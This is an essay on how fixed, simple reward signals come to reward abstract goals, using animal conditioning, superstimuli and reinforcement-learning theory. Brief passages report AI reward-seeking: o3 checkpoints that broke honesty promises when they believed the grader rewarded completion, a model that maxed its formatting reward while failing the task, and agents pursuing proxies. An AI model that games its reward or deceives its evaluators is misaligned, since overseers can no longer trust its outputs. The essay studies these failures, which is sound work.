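# How simple, fixed reward signals come to reward abstract concepts in learners smarter than the signal

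## A simple fixed judge and a learner that outgrows it

In reward learning, an animal, person or machine tries something, a mechanism scores the result, and whatever scored well becomes more likely next time. The mechanism is often far simpler than the learner it trains. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* reports that newborn babies make more expressions of liking for sugar water than for plain water or something bitter, perhaps because breast milk is sweet. Thirty years later, one of those babies might read food labels for fibre, keep up an old friendship and worry about what colleagues think. People want these things, sometimes more than they want sugar, even though no taste bud responds to a balanced diet and no circuit in the brainstem (the old and largely inborn stalk at the base of the brain) responds to friendship as such.

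The *fixed evaluator* is the scoring mechanism, which does not learn, or learns far less than the *learner*, the system it scores. AI developers have built a similar pair. They train language models against a *reward model*, a second model that scores outputs roughly as people would and may be less capable than the model it scores.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes how Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain along these lines. One part, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, learns throughout life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of rules that evolution fixed long ago, and it supplies the reward signals. The essay gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. Much of that shame comes from the fixed part, which has no representation of "scientist"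 or "admired". Evolution could hardly have put one there, because the concept forms during a person's life, in brain cells whose location the genes do not specify. Connecting a concept in a learner's head to a fixed signal that cannot read it is a problem of *grounding*.

Ilya Sutskever, a leading deep learning researcher, drew the same contrast on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. Smells come from chemicals, so it is easy to imagine evolution connecting a smell sensor to the brain's reward system. The brain has no sensor for good standing with other people and has to infer it from many pieces of information. Sutskever knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution made people care about their standing. He assumes this desire is inborn, but children might instead learn to want approval because it so often comes with food, warmth and comfort. It would then remain to explain how a learner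 goes from wanting warmth to wanting good standing, which is not obviously easier than explaining an inborn desire.

### The parts of a learner

*Reward* is a score that arrives after an action and makes the action more or less likely in future. When a small child bites a biscuit, the sweet taste is a *primary reward*, because the child did not have to learn to like sweetness.

A *policy* is the learner's way of choosing what to do in each situation. The child's policy may be just a habit of going to the kitchen and making a noise when hungry.

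A *value function* is the learner's own prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation. For example, a child brightens at the rattle of a biscuit tin because biscuits usually come next, even though the sound itself is not a reward.

A *world model* is a learner's learned picture of how things are and what leads to what, including its concepts. For example, it might include that the biscuits are in the round blue tin, that the tin is on the top shelf, and that standing on a chair would put it within reach. Standard theory keeps this picture separate from any view of what is good. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, argue that the two may instead form together, because a creature's goals determine which distinctions it draws. If so, what a learner already wants affects which concepts it can want next.

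A *proxy* is something measurable that usually accompanies what someone wants but is not the same thing. The blue tin is a proxy for biscuits.

*Distribution shift* is a change that makes new cases differ from the ones the learner trained on. For example, the same blue tin holds needles and thread at the grandmother's house.

### Three goals behind one score

The child on the grandmother's chair climbed well but got the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reserves its title phrase for cases like this, in which the learner still has the skills to reach the intended goal in a new setting, but its behaviour fits a different goal that also fitted the training cases. The term would not cover a child who fell off the chair, because that is a failure of skill.

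The same score can lead a learner to pursue the intended concept, a correlate of it, or the evaluator's score itself. Evolution has no intentions, so in its case the "intended" concept means whatever made the evaluator useful to the animal's ancestors. *What goals will AIs have?*, a list of hypotheses about future systems, makes much the same distinctions.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a well-known demonstration of a learner pursuing a correlate of the rewarded goal. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform video game, and rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. They expect learners to favour a correlate when it uses simpler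 features than the real goal or turns up more often.

It may also be the part of the reward that the learner can earn. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model rewarded for both correct answers and proper formatting. If the problems are too hard for the model, its formatting score rises to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero.

It is harder to tell when a learner is pursuing the score itself. Byrnes points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a penalty for lying, which sounds sensible, is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds terrible, because an undetected lie goes unpunished either way. But a learner can pursue the score itself only if its world model includes the evaluator, and many learners collect reward without any idea that something is scoring them.

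Some language models do have that notion. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the automated grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned the reverse. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model's behaviour doesn't reveal which of the two it is following, so ordinary training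 gives no warning of reward-seeking.

### One hundred foods

A score can leave much undecided. For example, a learner tastes 100 foods, and a fixed sweetness detector scores each sweet food 1 and any other food 0. Afterwards the learner has room to eat 50 of them.

Suppose first that 50 of the foods are both sweet and nourishing and the other 50 are neither. A learner that seeks sweet food eats the first 50 and collects 50 points. So does a learner that seeks nourishing food, and so does one that seeks whatever makes the detector fire. More tastings of the same foods would not distinguish these goals, since every score fits all three.

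Now suppose sweetness and nourishment coincide in only 96 of the foods: 48 are both, 48 are neither, two are sweet but not nourishing, and two (such as plain lentils and a boiled egg) are nourishing but not sweet. Seeking sweet food still earns 50 points, while seeking nourishing food earns 48.

Two points may not sound like much, but the evidence behind them mounts up fast. Treat each goal as a guess about which foods will score, and allow a chance *e* that any single score is a fluke. "Sweet" fits all 100 scores and "nourishing" fits 96, so the evidence favours "sweet" by a factor of

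((1 − *e*) / *e*)⁴

With *e* at 10%, that is 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. In the first case, with no exceptions, the factor is exactly 1 for any *e*, so the learner keeps its initial leaning.

A less exacting learner might not respond to the two missing points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the share of training cases that separate two goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, a policy that pursues the unrewarded goal can still pass as good enough. The paper is about a designer who rewards the right goal but gets a policy that pursues the wrong one. Here the detector rewards sweetness, so the same tolerance would let a taste for nourishing food survive.

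Then somebody serves a jelly made with a calorie-free sweetener. Only the learner that seeks nourishment turns it down. Telling the other two apart takes a stranger offer, such as a wire that makes the detector fire with no food in the mouth.

| On offer | Detector's score | Seeks nourishing food | Seeks sweet food | Seeks the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe fruit | 1 | takes it | takes it | takes it |
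| Plain lentils | 0 | takes them | leaves them | leaves them |
| Sweetener jelly | 1 | leaves it | takes it | takes it |
| Wire to the detector | 1 | leaves it | leaves it | takes it |

The learners that take the jelly or the wire show *proxy capture*, meaning that they pursue the signal, or an easily obtained correlate of it, instead of what the signal stood for. (If the detector scored by strength and the jelly were sweeter than any fruit, the jelly would also be a *superstimulus*, something an evaluator scores above the real thing.) The detector keeps giving the jelly a 1, so a learner that had somehow settled on nourishing food and tried the jelly out of curiosity would get further evidence against its own goal.

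### A second detector

Real mice, however, come to prefer sugar to an equally sweet solution of sweetener within 48 hours, according to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, even though both activate the same receptors on the tongue (*Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*). *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2022) traces the preference to cells in the lining of the upper intestine that signal to the brain through the vagus nerve within seconds. Silencing the nerve fibres that carry such signals stops the preference from forming but leaves the inborn attraction to sweetness intact, according to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*. Something similar may happen in people. According to *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing*, volunteers could not tell matched solutions of sugar and the sweetener sucralose apart, but only the sugar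 activated dopamine regions of the midbrain associated with reward.

So the mouse has at least two evaluators, and the second catches the jelly. The gut cells respond to sugar as a particular transporter carries it into them, so they don't exactly detect nutrition. When Buchanan and colleagues put a synthetic sugar into the intestine that the transporter accepts but the cell cannot metabolise, the vagus nerve fired. It did not fire for fructose, which does supply energy. The second detector narrows the gap between the score and the concept, but a chemist can still produce both false positives and false negatives.

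### What settles the goal

When the scores fit several goals equally well, something other than the scores must determine which one the learner adopts. Part of it is the learner's own makeup. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, matching colour rather than shape, although nothing in the reward had favoured colour.

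Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference in a similar test. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, and shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, which is a reason not to expect the same feature to dominate every time. The choices still followed a pattern. Brown and Young gave each object a single desirability score per agent, and those scores predicted which of two objects the agent would pick more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents that trained on one goal and then another kept some preference for the first, and when the two goals shared a feature, the new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

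The learner's surroundings also matter, because they determine which exceptions it meets. In CoinRun, moving the coin to a random place in 2% of training levels made the learner much better at pursuing the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in one corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a variant with the cheese on a dish, moving it in about 1% of the mazes was enough.

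That remedy works because the reward in these experiments was tied to the coin and the cheese. With a sweetness detector, it backfires. If forty of the 100 foods are exceptions instead of four, split evenly as before, the learner that seeks nourishing food collects 30 points instead of 48, while the one that seeks sweet food still collects 50. More experience of the world therefore only strengthens the learner's pursuit of the proxy. A learner under such a detector will settle on nourishing food only if something besides the score leads it there: the concepts it already has, what it is attending to when the reward arrives, or whoever chooses its meals.

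## 1930s to 2026: how reward spreads from sweetness to whatever predicts food

A chimpanzee will lift heavy weights to get poker chips once it learns that it can trade them for grapes, even though it has no inborn interest in the chips. Psychologists call this *conditioned reinforcement*, in which something neutral becomes rewarding because it regularly comes before something that already is. A textbook chapter, *What Can Different Brains Do with Reward?* (2011), calls such things secondary rewards because they get their power by association with primary ones. Further association might make a person want a healthy diet or the good opinion of colleagues.

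### Working for poker chips

John Wolfe of the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology published the best-known experiments in 1936. He taught six young chimpanzees to put chips into a vending machine that gave one grape for each white chip. According to *Payday for Primates*, a popular account in Natural History (1947), the chimpanzees cared less for the chips than for toys until they learned that the chips bought grapes. After that, three females who shared a cage scrambled for the chips and stole them from one another. Brass slugs fitted the slot but bought nothing, and the chimpanzees ignored them within a few days.

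Wolfe next made the animals earn their chips by lifting a weighted handle. They worked as readily for chips as for grapes, and did nothing when the machine held slugs. Moos, a six-year-old male, once earned 185 chips within ten minutes by lifting an eighteen-pound handle. But when Wolfe gave him 30 chips beforehand, he lifted the handle only 13 times.

If each chip carried a fixed amount of reward, Moos should have worked about as hard for the thirty-first as for the first. Thirsty chimpanzees also passed over the chips that bought grapes and picked red ones, which bought water. Yellow chips bought a ride home on the experimenter's back, and a female, Bula, grabbed one soon after he put a white rat down beside her. These animals seem to have treated chips at least partly as a means, keeping track of what each would buy and whether they wanted it at that moment.

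The tokens were nearly as rewarding as food. De Petrillo, Caroli and colleagues (2019) recount in *Evolutionary origins of money categorization and exchange* that three of Wolfe's chimpanzees lifted weights about equally well for either, while a fourth did better for food. They also describe experiments that John Cowles published in 1937, in which two chimpanzees quickly learned to tell the right choice from the wrong one for either food or tokens, though one of them did better overall with food. Cowles's result matters more here than the weight-lifting because it shows that an animal can learn something new with tokens as the reward.

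The chimpanzees differed in how much delay they tolerated between earning a chip and spending it. Velt worked hard if he could spend each chip at once, but stopped working when he had to keep his chips for an hour. Moos and Bimba worked for chips that they could not spend until the next day. Tokens may be unusual in this respect. A research grant summary on Grantome describes them as bridging long delays in a way that other conditioned reinforcers do not. Results with tokens may therefore overstate what an ordinary light or tone could do.

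Some writers took the chips as evidence of symbolic thought. B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist, recalls in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 21* that he trained a rat to do something similar to show that ordinary reward learning could explain the behaviour. The rat shows that association is enough for the basic performance, though the chimpanzees may have used more than association.

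In earlier studies, six capuchin monkeys had traded tokens for food. De Petrillo and her co-workers stopped giving food for those tokens, but an experimenter kept holding out a hand and asking for them. All the monkeys eventually stopped handing them over, some after more sessions than others. When the researchers later scattered four kinds of object on the floor, the monkeys handed over about as few of these tokens as of objects that had never been exchanged for food.

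In the 1930s, a capuchin named Trader, who had learned to barter with visitors at the San Diego zoo, was less consistent. He kept offering green chips for bread he would not eat, and sometimes offered yellow chips, which got him nothing. *Natural History* suggests that he liked making a deal for its own sake. A simpler explanation is that chips of other colours still earned him rewards, which kept him trading.

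### Four trials with a grape and four without

Computer scientists have a rule for how value spreads backwards like this. In temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, a learner corrects each prediction by means of the next one, without waiting for the final outcome:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the value the learner currently gives to a situation *s*, *r* is the reward it receives as it leaves *s*, and *s′* is the next situation. The discount γ makes later reward count for less, and the step size α sets how far one experience moves V(s). The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between what the learner just found out and what it expected.

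Suppose a chimpanzee pulls a lever, gets a token, and trades the token for a grape worth 1. Set the learning rate α to 0.5 and the discount factor γ to 0.9, and start the values of the lever and token at 0. On the first trial, the lever's value stays at 0 because the token has no value yet. The grape is unexpected, so the error is 1 and the token's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the lever leads to a token worth 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the lever's value rises to 0.225, although the lever has never produced a grape directly. After four trials, the experimenter takes the grapes away.

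| Trial | Grape? | Error on getting the token | Lever's value afterwards | Error when the grape is due | Token's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | yes | +0.45 | 0.225 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | yes | +0.45 | 0.45 | +0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | yes | +0.34 | 0.62 | +0.125 | 0.94 |
| 5 | no | +0.23 | 0.73 | −0.94 | 0.47 |
| 6 | no | −0.31 | 0.58 | −0.47 | 0.23 |
| 7 | no | −0.37 | 0.39 | −0.23 | 0.12 |
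| 8 | no | −0.29 | 0.25 | −0.12 | 0.06 |

The token loses half its value each time the chimpanzee trades it for nothing. If the grapes had kept coming, the token's value would have approached 1 and the lever's 0.9. The lever's value still rises on the fifth trial, because the animal gets its token before it finds out that the token no longer brings a grape. By the eighth trial, the lever's value is four times the token's.

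An older rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972, lacks the term γV(s′) and compares the current value only with the reward itself. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes it as a common model of how cues gain value. The rule can explain why the token gains value but not why the lever does, since the lever never leads directly to a grape.

Value spreads from unpleasant things too. Rigoli, a psychologist in London, cites evidence that rats avoid pressing a lever if it triggers a cue that used to precede an electric shock. Other animals prefer options that lead to a cue signaling that no shock is coming.

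The discount limits how far value can spread back from the token. Each extra link multiplies the value by 0.9, so a cue ten steps before the token has a value of at most 0.35, and a cue fifty steps before it at most 0.005. A long chain needs rewards along the way, or steps that cover more time.

### Dopamine as the prediction error

The firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain follows much the same pattern as the error columns in the table. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared the temporal-difference rule with recordings of these neurons in monkeys. An unexpected drop of fruit juice made the neurons fire in a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the signal, and the juice no longer changed their firing. When the signal came but the juice did not, their firing fell below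 its usual rate at about the time the juice was due.

That dip is hard to explain if the neurons' firing simply tracks pleasure, because there was nothing at that moment to respond to. It corresponds to the −0.94 on the fifth trial. In the grape example, the burst at the signal would come when the lever appears, because the chimpanzee had no warning that it would.

*A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the bursts cause learning, which recordings cannot show. A rat that has learned that one cue means sugar learns little about a second cue added alongside it, because it already expects the sugar. When the researchers used light to make the rats' dopamine neurons fire as the expected sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue.

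Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain follows the temporal-difference rule. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations* that dopamine release in mice better fits a rule by which the animal looks back from a reward to find its cause. Under either rule a cue gains value by leading to reward, but the rules differ in how the brain works out which cue deserves the credit.

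### The tongue and the gut

In the table, the grape was assigned a value of 1. In a real animal, part of the value of sweet food comes from sweet-sensing cells on the tongue. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2003), in *The Receptors for Mammalian Sweet and Umami Taste*, engineered mice whose sweet-sensing cells carried a receptor for a synthetic opiate. The mice became strongly attracted to the opiate. So the inborn circuit rewards activity in those cells, whatever triggers it, which is also why a sweetener can be more rewarding than fruit.

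According to *What Can Different Brains Do with Reward?*, evolution did not produce dedicated reward receptors, and animals must learn the sensory properties of whatever rewards them. That claim is too strong for sweetness, since newborn babies like sugar water. It fits the rest of a food's flavour much better, because nobody is born wanting the smell of coffee. A smell can gain value by coming with sweetness, as the token did by coming before the grape, or from what happens after the food is swallowed.

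Sclafani and Nissenbaum (1988) separated these two routes in *Robust Conditioned Flavor Preference Produced by Intragastric Starch Infusions in Rats*. When rats drank water with one flavour, a tube delivered starch directly into their stomachs. When they drank water with another flavour, it delivered plain water. The rats came to prefer the flavour paired with starch, although the starch never touched their tongues.

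In *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied mice that could not taste sweetness because they lacked an ion channel that taste cells need to pass on the signal. At first the mice showed no preference for sugar water over plain water. Over several days the researchers offered sugar water on one side of the cage and plain water on the other, and the mice came to favour the sugar side. When the researchers used the calorie-free sweetener sucralose instead of sugar, the mice developed no preference.

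The same experiments measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum important for reward. Both sugar and sucralose raised dopamine in normal mice, but only sugar raised it in the mice that couldn't taste sweetness. The tongue and the gut therefore seem to send signals to the same learning system, and a flavour's value can depend on both.

In *The Gut–Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) traced the gut's sugar signal from the vagus nerve to a group of neurons in the brainstem. Silencing either the nerve or these neurons kept mice from developing their usual preference for sugar. When the researchers artificially activated the neurons while mice drank something they had liked less, the mice came to prefer that drink.

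This last result shows that the gut circuit raises the value of whatever flavour the animal is tasting, though it produces no flavour of its own. The circuit responds more slowly than the tongue, but to something closer to what the animal needs.

Corrections can also lower the value of a food. Lithium chloride makes rats sick, and a rat that falls sick after drinking sugar water turns against it, even though it still tastes sweet. Rats also have to learn how hunger affects the value of food. In a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine, which Rigoli describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then let some of them eat their fill. While the lever gave no food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only after pressing brought food again and they learned that it was worth less to them when they were full.

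### "Liking" as an editable draft

If the tongue and the gut both add to reward, a calorie-free jelly will always earn reward for its taste, and a nourishing sweet food will earn reward twice. Peter Dayan, a co-author of the 1997 dopamine paper, proposes a tidier arrangement in *"Liking" as an Early and Editable Draft of Long-Run Affective Value* (2022). Researchers distinguish "liking", the immediate pleasure of a thing, from "wanting", the motivation to get it. In advanced addiction, for example, a person can crave a drug that gives little pleasure. On Dayan's account, liking is a quick first estimate of something's long-run value, which the brain can cancel later.

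The mathematics comes from machine learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, looked for ways to give a learner extra reward early on without changing what it should ultimately do. Their solution assigns each situation a provisional score Φ, and adds to the ordinary reward the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A learner gets a bonus as soon as it enters a promising situation and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole run, these gains and losses add up to the same total whatever the learner does, so the best policy doesn't change. The early bonuses can still make learning much faster, because the learner can tell it is on the right track before the final outcome.

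For food, Φ is 1 while something sweet is in the mouth and 0 before and after. We set γ to 1 for simplicity and assume that the gut measures nourishment perfectly.

| Food | First bite | Draft cancelled | From the gut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe fruit | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Plain lentils | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Sweetener jelly | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that maximises total reward will eat the lentils and leave the jelly, which a sweetness detector alone could never teach it to do. It can still enjoy the first bite of jelly, because the tongue sends the same reward signal every time.

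The cancellation must be incomplete in real animals, because rats and mice keep choosing sweetener over plain water. The arrangement also depends on the later score being accurate. A drink made with the synthetic sugar that fools the mouse's gut would keep a score it should have lost. A known circuit delivers the later score for food, but nobody has identified an equivalent for friendship or honesty.

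### When the primary reward stops

Money is an easy case for conditioned reinforcement because it keeps buying things. Skinner thought that money, praise and school grades were especially powerful because they accompany many different primary rewards. Rigoli says experiments have given this at best modest support, and suspects that predicting a reward in many different settings matters more. Goals that no longer lead to reward are a harder test, since the temporal-difference rule predicts that their value will fade.

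Gordon Allport, a Harvard psychologist, argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that many adult motives become independent of the needs they grew out of. He called such motives functionally autonomous. A sailor may first come to love the sea while earning a living on it. Years later he is a rich banker who no longer needs the sea, but he longs for it as much as ever. A craftsman cannot bring himself to do shoddy work, although his income no longer depends on doing it well.

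"Autonomy" names the persistence of these motives without explaining it. In *Functional Autonomy of Motives as an Extinction Phenomenon* (1942), David McClelland suggested more simply that they are learned motives that have not yet faded. The arithmetic above supports him in the sailor's case. A token loses value only when the chimpanzee trades it and gets nothing, so if the chimpanzee never saw another token after the fourth trial, its estimate would stay at 0.94 for life. The sailor who became a banker is in much the same position if he never goes back to sea.

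Allport's craftsman is harder to explain, since he does careful work every day for no extra pay. Customers may well praise him, or he may enjoy feeling competent, but the theory is very hard to test if a critic can always suggest another hidden reward.

Animal experiments allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter controls the rewards. Rigoli distinguishes a means, which matters for what it leads to, from an end, which the learner values in itself. To find out whether a cue is a means or an end, an experimenter can spoil the food and see whether the animal still wants the cue. In 2005, Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a visual cue came before sugar water, then spoiled the sugar water by giving it along with lithium chloride. Afterwards the rats still pressed a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water.

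A cue that predicts another cue, rather than the food itself, may depend even less on the food's current value. In experiments by Rescorla (1980), animals learned that a light came before food, and later that a tone came before the light. After the experimenters devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. But salivating at a tone and working to hear it may depend on different learned predictors, and researchers have yet to test whether animals would work to hear such a tone after the food lost value.

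Rigoli concludes that conditioned reinforcement adds new ends to the *reward function*, the set of things a learner treats as good or bad in themselves. Evolution may have favoured this because it saves effort. Someone who wants money for its own sake doesn't have to work out each time what it will buy, much as a chess player aims for a strong position without calculating every line to checkmate.

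But a cue can keep its value after its reward has lost value, even if the animal doesn't value the cue for its own sake. The rats in Parkinson's experiment had fallen sick after sugar water, not after the cue, so they had not yet had any experience that would lower the cue's value. The temporal-difference rule predicts their behavior, because their estimate of the cue's value was out of date. A cue valued for its own sake should also keep motivating animals when no primary reward follows it, but Rigoli accepts that conditioned reinforcers stop doing so after enough such presentations.

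Rigoli answers that the value may survive in other settings. Animals that have stopped salivating at a cue in one chamber can start again when they meet it in another, though whether they would also work for it again is an open question. He also points out that people acquire most of their ethical values by the end of adolescence and largely keep them. That fits his view, but it would also happen if the people around them kept rewarding the same values.

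### Wanting what other people want

Rigoli also proposes that people can come to value something that has never been paired with a primary reward. They infer what others are after and start to want it for its own sake, which he calls imitative incentive learning. The best evidence comes from a 2008 experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. At first, getting a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve the children's performance. They then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children were doing. Afterwards, the discs did improve their performance on another task, although the discs were never exchanged for anything.

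Some psychologists would say that the children had not acquired a new ultimate goal. In their view, people imitate to bond with others or show that they belong, and these are inborn social rewards. A disc would then be a means of having what the other children have. Rigoli replies that people also imitate when nobody is there to bond with. In Albert Bandura's 1961 experiments, children who had watched an adult attack a doll later did the same in a non-social setting. This is a fair reply about the doll, but it helps less with the discs because the children received them from someone else.

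Lights, tones, chips and discs each have a particular look or sound, but generosity or respect for tradition can take almost any form. Rigoli suggests that the brain might come to value such abstract goals by generalising. For example, someone might win approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents, and come to value each of these. Their brain then infers that what these have in common is respect for tradition, and they pursue it even in situations where they have never been rewarded. He stresses that this is speculative and untested. The same three habits would also fit "pleasing my parents", and the brain could not tell from the approval alone which of the two to value.

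## 1950 to the present: stimuli that score higher than the real thing

Value spreads backwards from whatever the fixed evaluator scores highly, which can be a superstimulus. A superstimulus, such as a jelly sweeter than any fruit, scores higher than the thing the evaluator evolved to detect. Biologists usually call it a "supernormal stimulus" and have reported examples in birds, fish, frogs and insects.

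### A red rod with three white rings

Newly hatched herring gulls peck at the red spot on their parent's yellow bill, which prompts the parent to bring up food. In 1950 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his co-worker A. C. Perdeck published experiments in which they showed chicks slightly altered model heads. A long, narrow bill attracted more pecks than an accurate one. The chicks pecked most at a thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, though it hardly resembled a gull.

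Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested it in a closely related species. She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent, and showed them each model for 30 seconds. On average they pecked the rod 21.7 times and a card cut-out of an adult's head 17.1 times.

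In another experiment, with 22 chicks, she gave the cut-out one feature of the rod at a time.

| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a mostly red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Red rod with white rings | 20.9 |

Only the stripes made a clear difference by themselves. This counts against Tinbergen and Perdeck's own explanation, that a chick crouching in the nest sees the bill from below, so the red spot looks long and thin. Length and thinness had almost no effect alone, and a cut-out of the bill as seen from below did no better than the ordinary one.

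In a similar test, however, the chicks pecked the rod 22.0 times and the ordinary head 20.1 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the six models in this test had three of the rod's four features, and Ross-Smith suspects that so many attractive models made the chicks peck harder at everything.

It is also unclear whether chicks treat the rod as an exaggerated parent. They may take it for food, since they eat worms and small fish, which can be thin, reddish and striped. Researchers noticed in 1981 that gull chicks called to model heads but were fairly quiet with rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. If the chicks do take the rod for food, it triggers a different detector from the one for bills. Ross-Smith found some support for the food explanation, because her chicks tended to choose food that shared features with the rod. She could not rule out that the preference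 is an accident of how a chick's nervous system works.

Other species respond differently. Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* reports that the chicks did not peck more at a very long, thin beak than at a normal one. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* reports that tern chicks pecked more at a red beak with a black tip than at a plain red one. Adult Arctic terns have plain red beaks in the breeding season and black-tipped beaks in winter, when there are no chicks to feed.

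### The experiment Tinbergen never did

Textbooks often cite an earlier experiment, in which Tinbergen showed herring gull chicks model bills with patches of different colours, as proof that the chicks prefer red. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that in the original data the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later said that the chicks might have lost interest in the red-patched model because he had shown it more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures to compensate. Later still, he described an experiment in which he had shown every model equally often, but he never carried out that experiment.

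Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, recalls that Tinbergen had left his data sheets at Leiden University, and that students on ten Cate's course suggested repeating the work. Red again failed to come first with the original design, but it did when they showed all the models equally often, and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen's guess was therefore right, although his published accounts were wrong. The repeat also confirmed that chicks lose interest in a model they see too often.

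### Giant eggs and beer bottles

Many ground-nesting birds will sit on almost anything round. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Tinbergen described oystercatchers offered one of their own eggs, a larger herring gull egg and a giant model egg. They usually chose the giant egg, though they could hardly straddle it. Ross-Smith lists similar findings on egg size or colour for herring gulls, greylag geese and pied flycatchers.

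The most famous case outside the laboratory involves Australian jewel beetles. WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) describes how the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles in Western Australia in the early 1980s. Female jewel beetles are large, golden brown and covered in dimples. The bottles were larger, the same colour, and had rows of small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted males. They saw six males mount the bottles. None left until the researchers removed it, and one stayed on while ants bit its genitals.

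Four bottles are too few to separate the effects of colour, size and bumps, but they show how completely a superstimulus can hold an animal's attention. According to WGBH, brewers later removed the bumps to protect the beetles, though this may be only a rumour.

### Why the score keeps rising

*Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) argued from experiments on many species that an inborn response usually depends on only a few features of a situation. A male stickleback attacks a crude model with a red belly much more fiercely than an accurate model without one. A robin defending its territory attacks a bundle of red feathers and ignores a stuffed young robin whose breast is brown. Such errors are rare in the wild, where a red thing entering a stickleback's territory is nearly always another male.

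A detector built this way only had to separate the cases the animal's ancestors met. For example, suppose the only round objects near a bird's nest are its own eggs, which are 6 to 8 cm long, and pebbles of 1 to 3 cm. One possible detector scores an object by its length. Another scores objects highest at 7 cm and lower the further they are from that length. Both score every egg above every pebble, so natural selection would do little to favour the second. It may even favour the first, because larger eggs tend to produce stronger chicks. If a researcher then puts a 20 cm plaster egg beside the nest, the first detector scores it at 20, more than twice as high as any real egg, while the second gives it a low score.

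The bird encountered the plaster egg without searching for it. Stimuli that score higher than the real thing turn up much sooner when a process searches for whatever scores best, such as a food company's product development or the training of a language model against a reward model.

In 1993, Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak evolved small artificial neural networks to respond to crude pictures of long-tailed birds, which stood for the networks' own species, and to ignore short-tailed ones. The networks often came to respond more strongly to tails longer than any they had met. Nobody had selected for that preference, and it showed only when a longer tail appeared. Enquist and Arak suggested that such preferences could drive the evolution of extravagant ornaments even if the ornaments indicated nothing useful about the male.

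Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that such simple networks may be a poor guide to real animals, which recognise one another in much richer ways. The result also depends on what the networks evolved to reject. If extremely long tails had belonged to another species, the networks would have come under pressure to reject them too.

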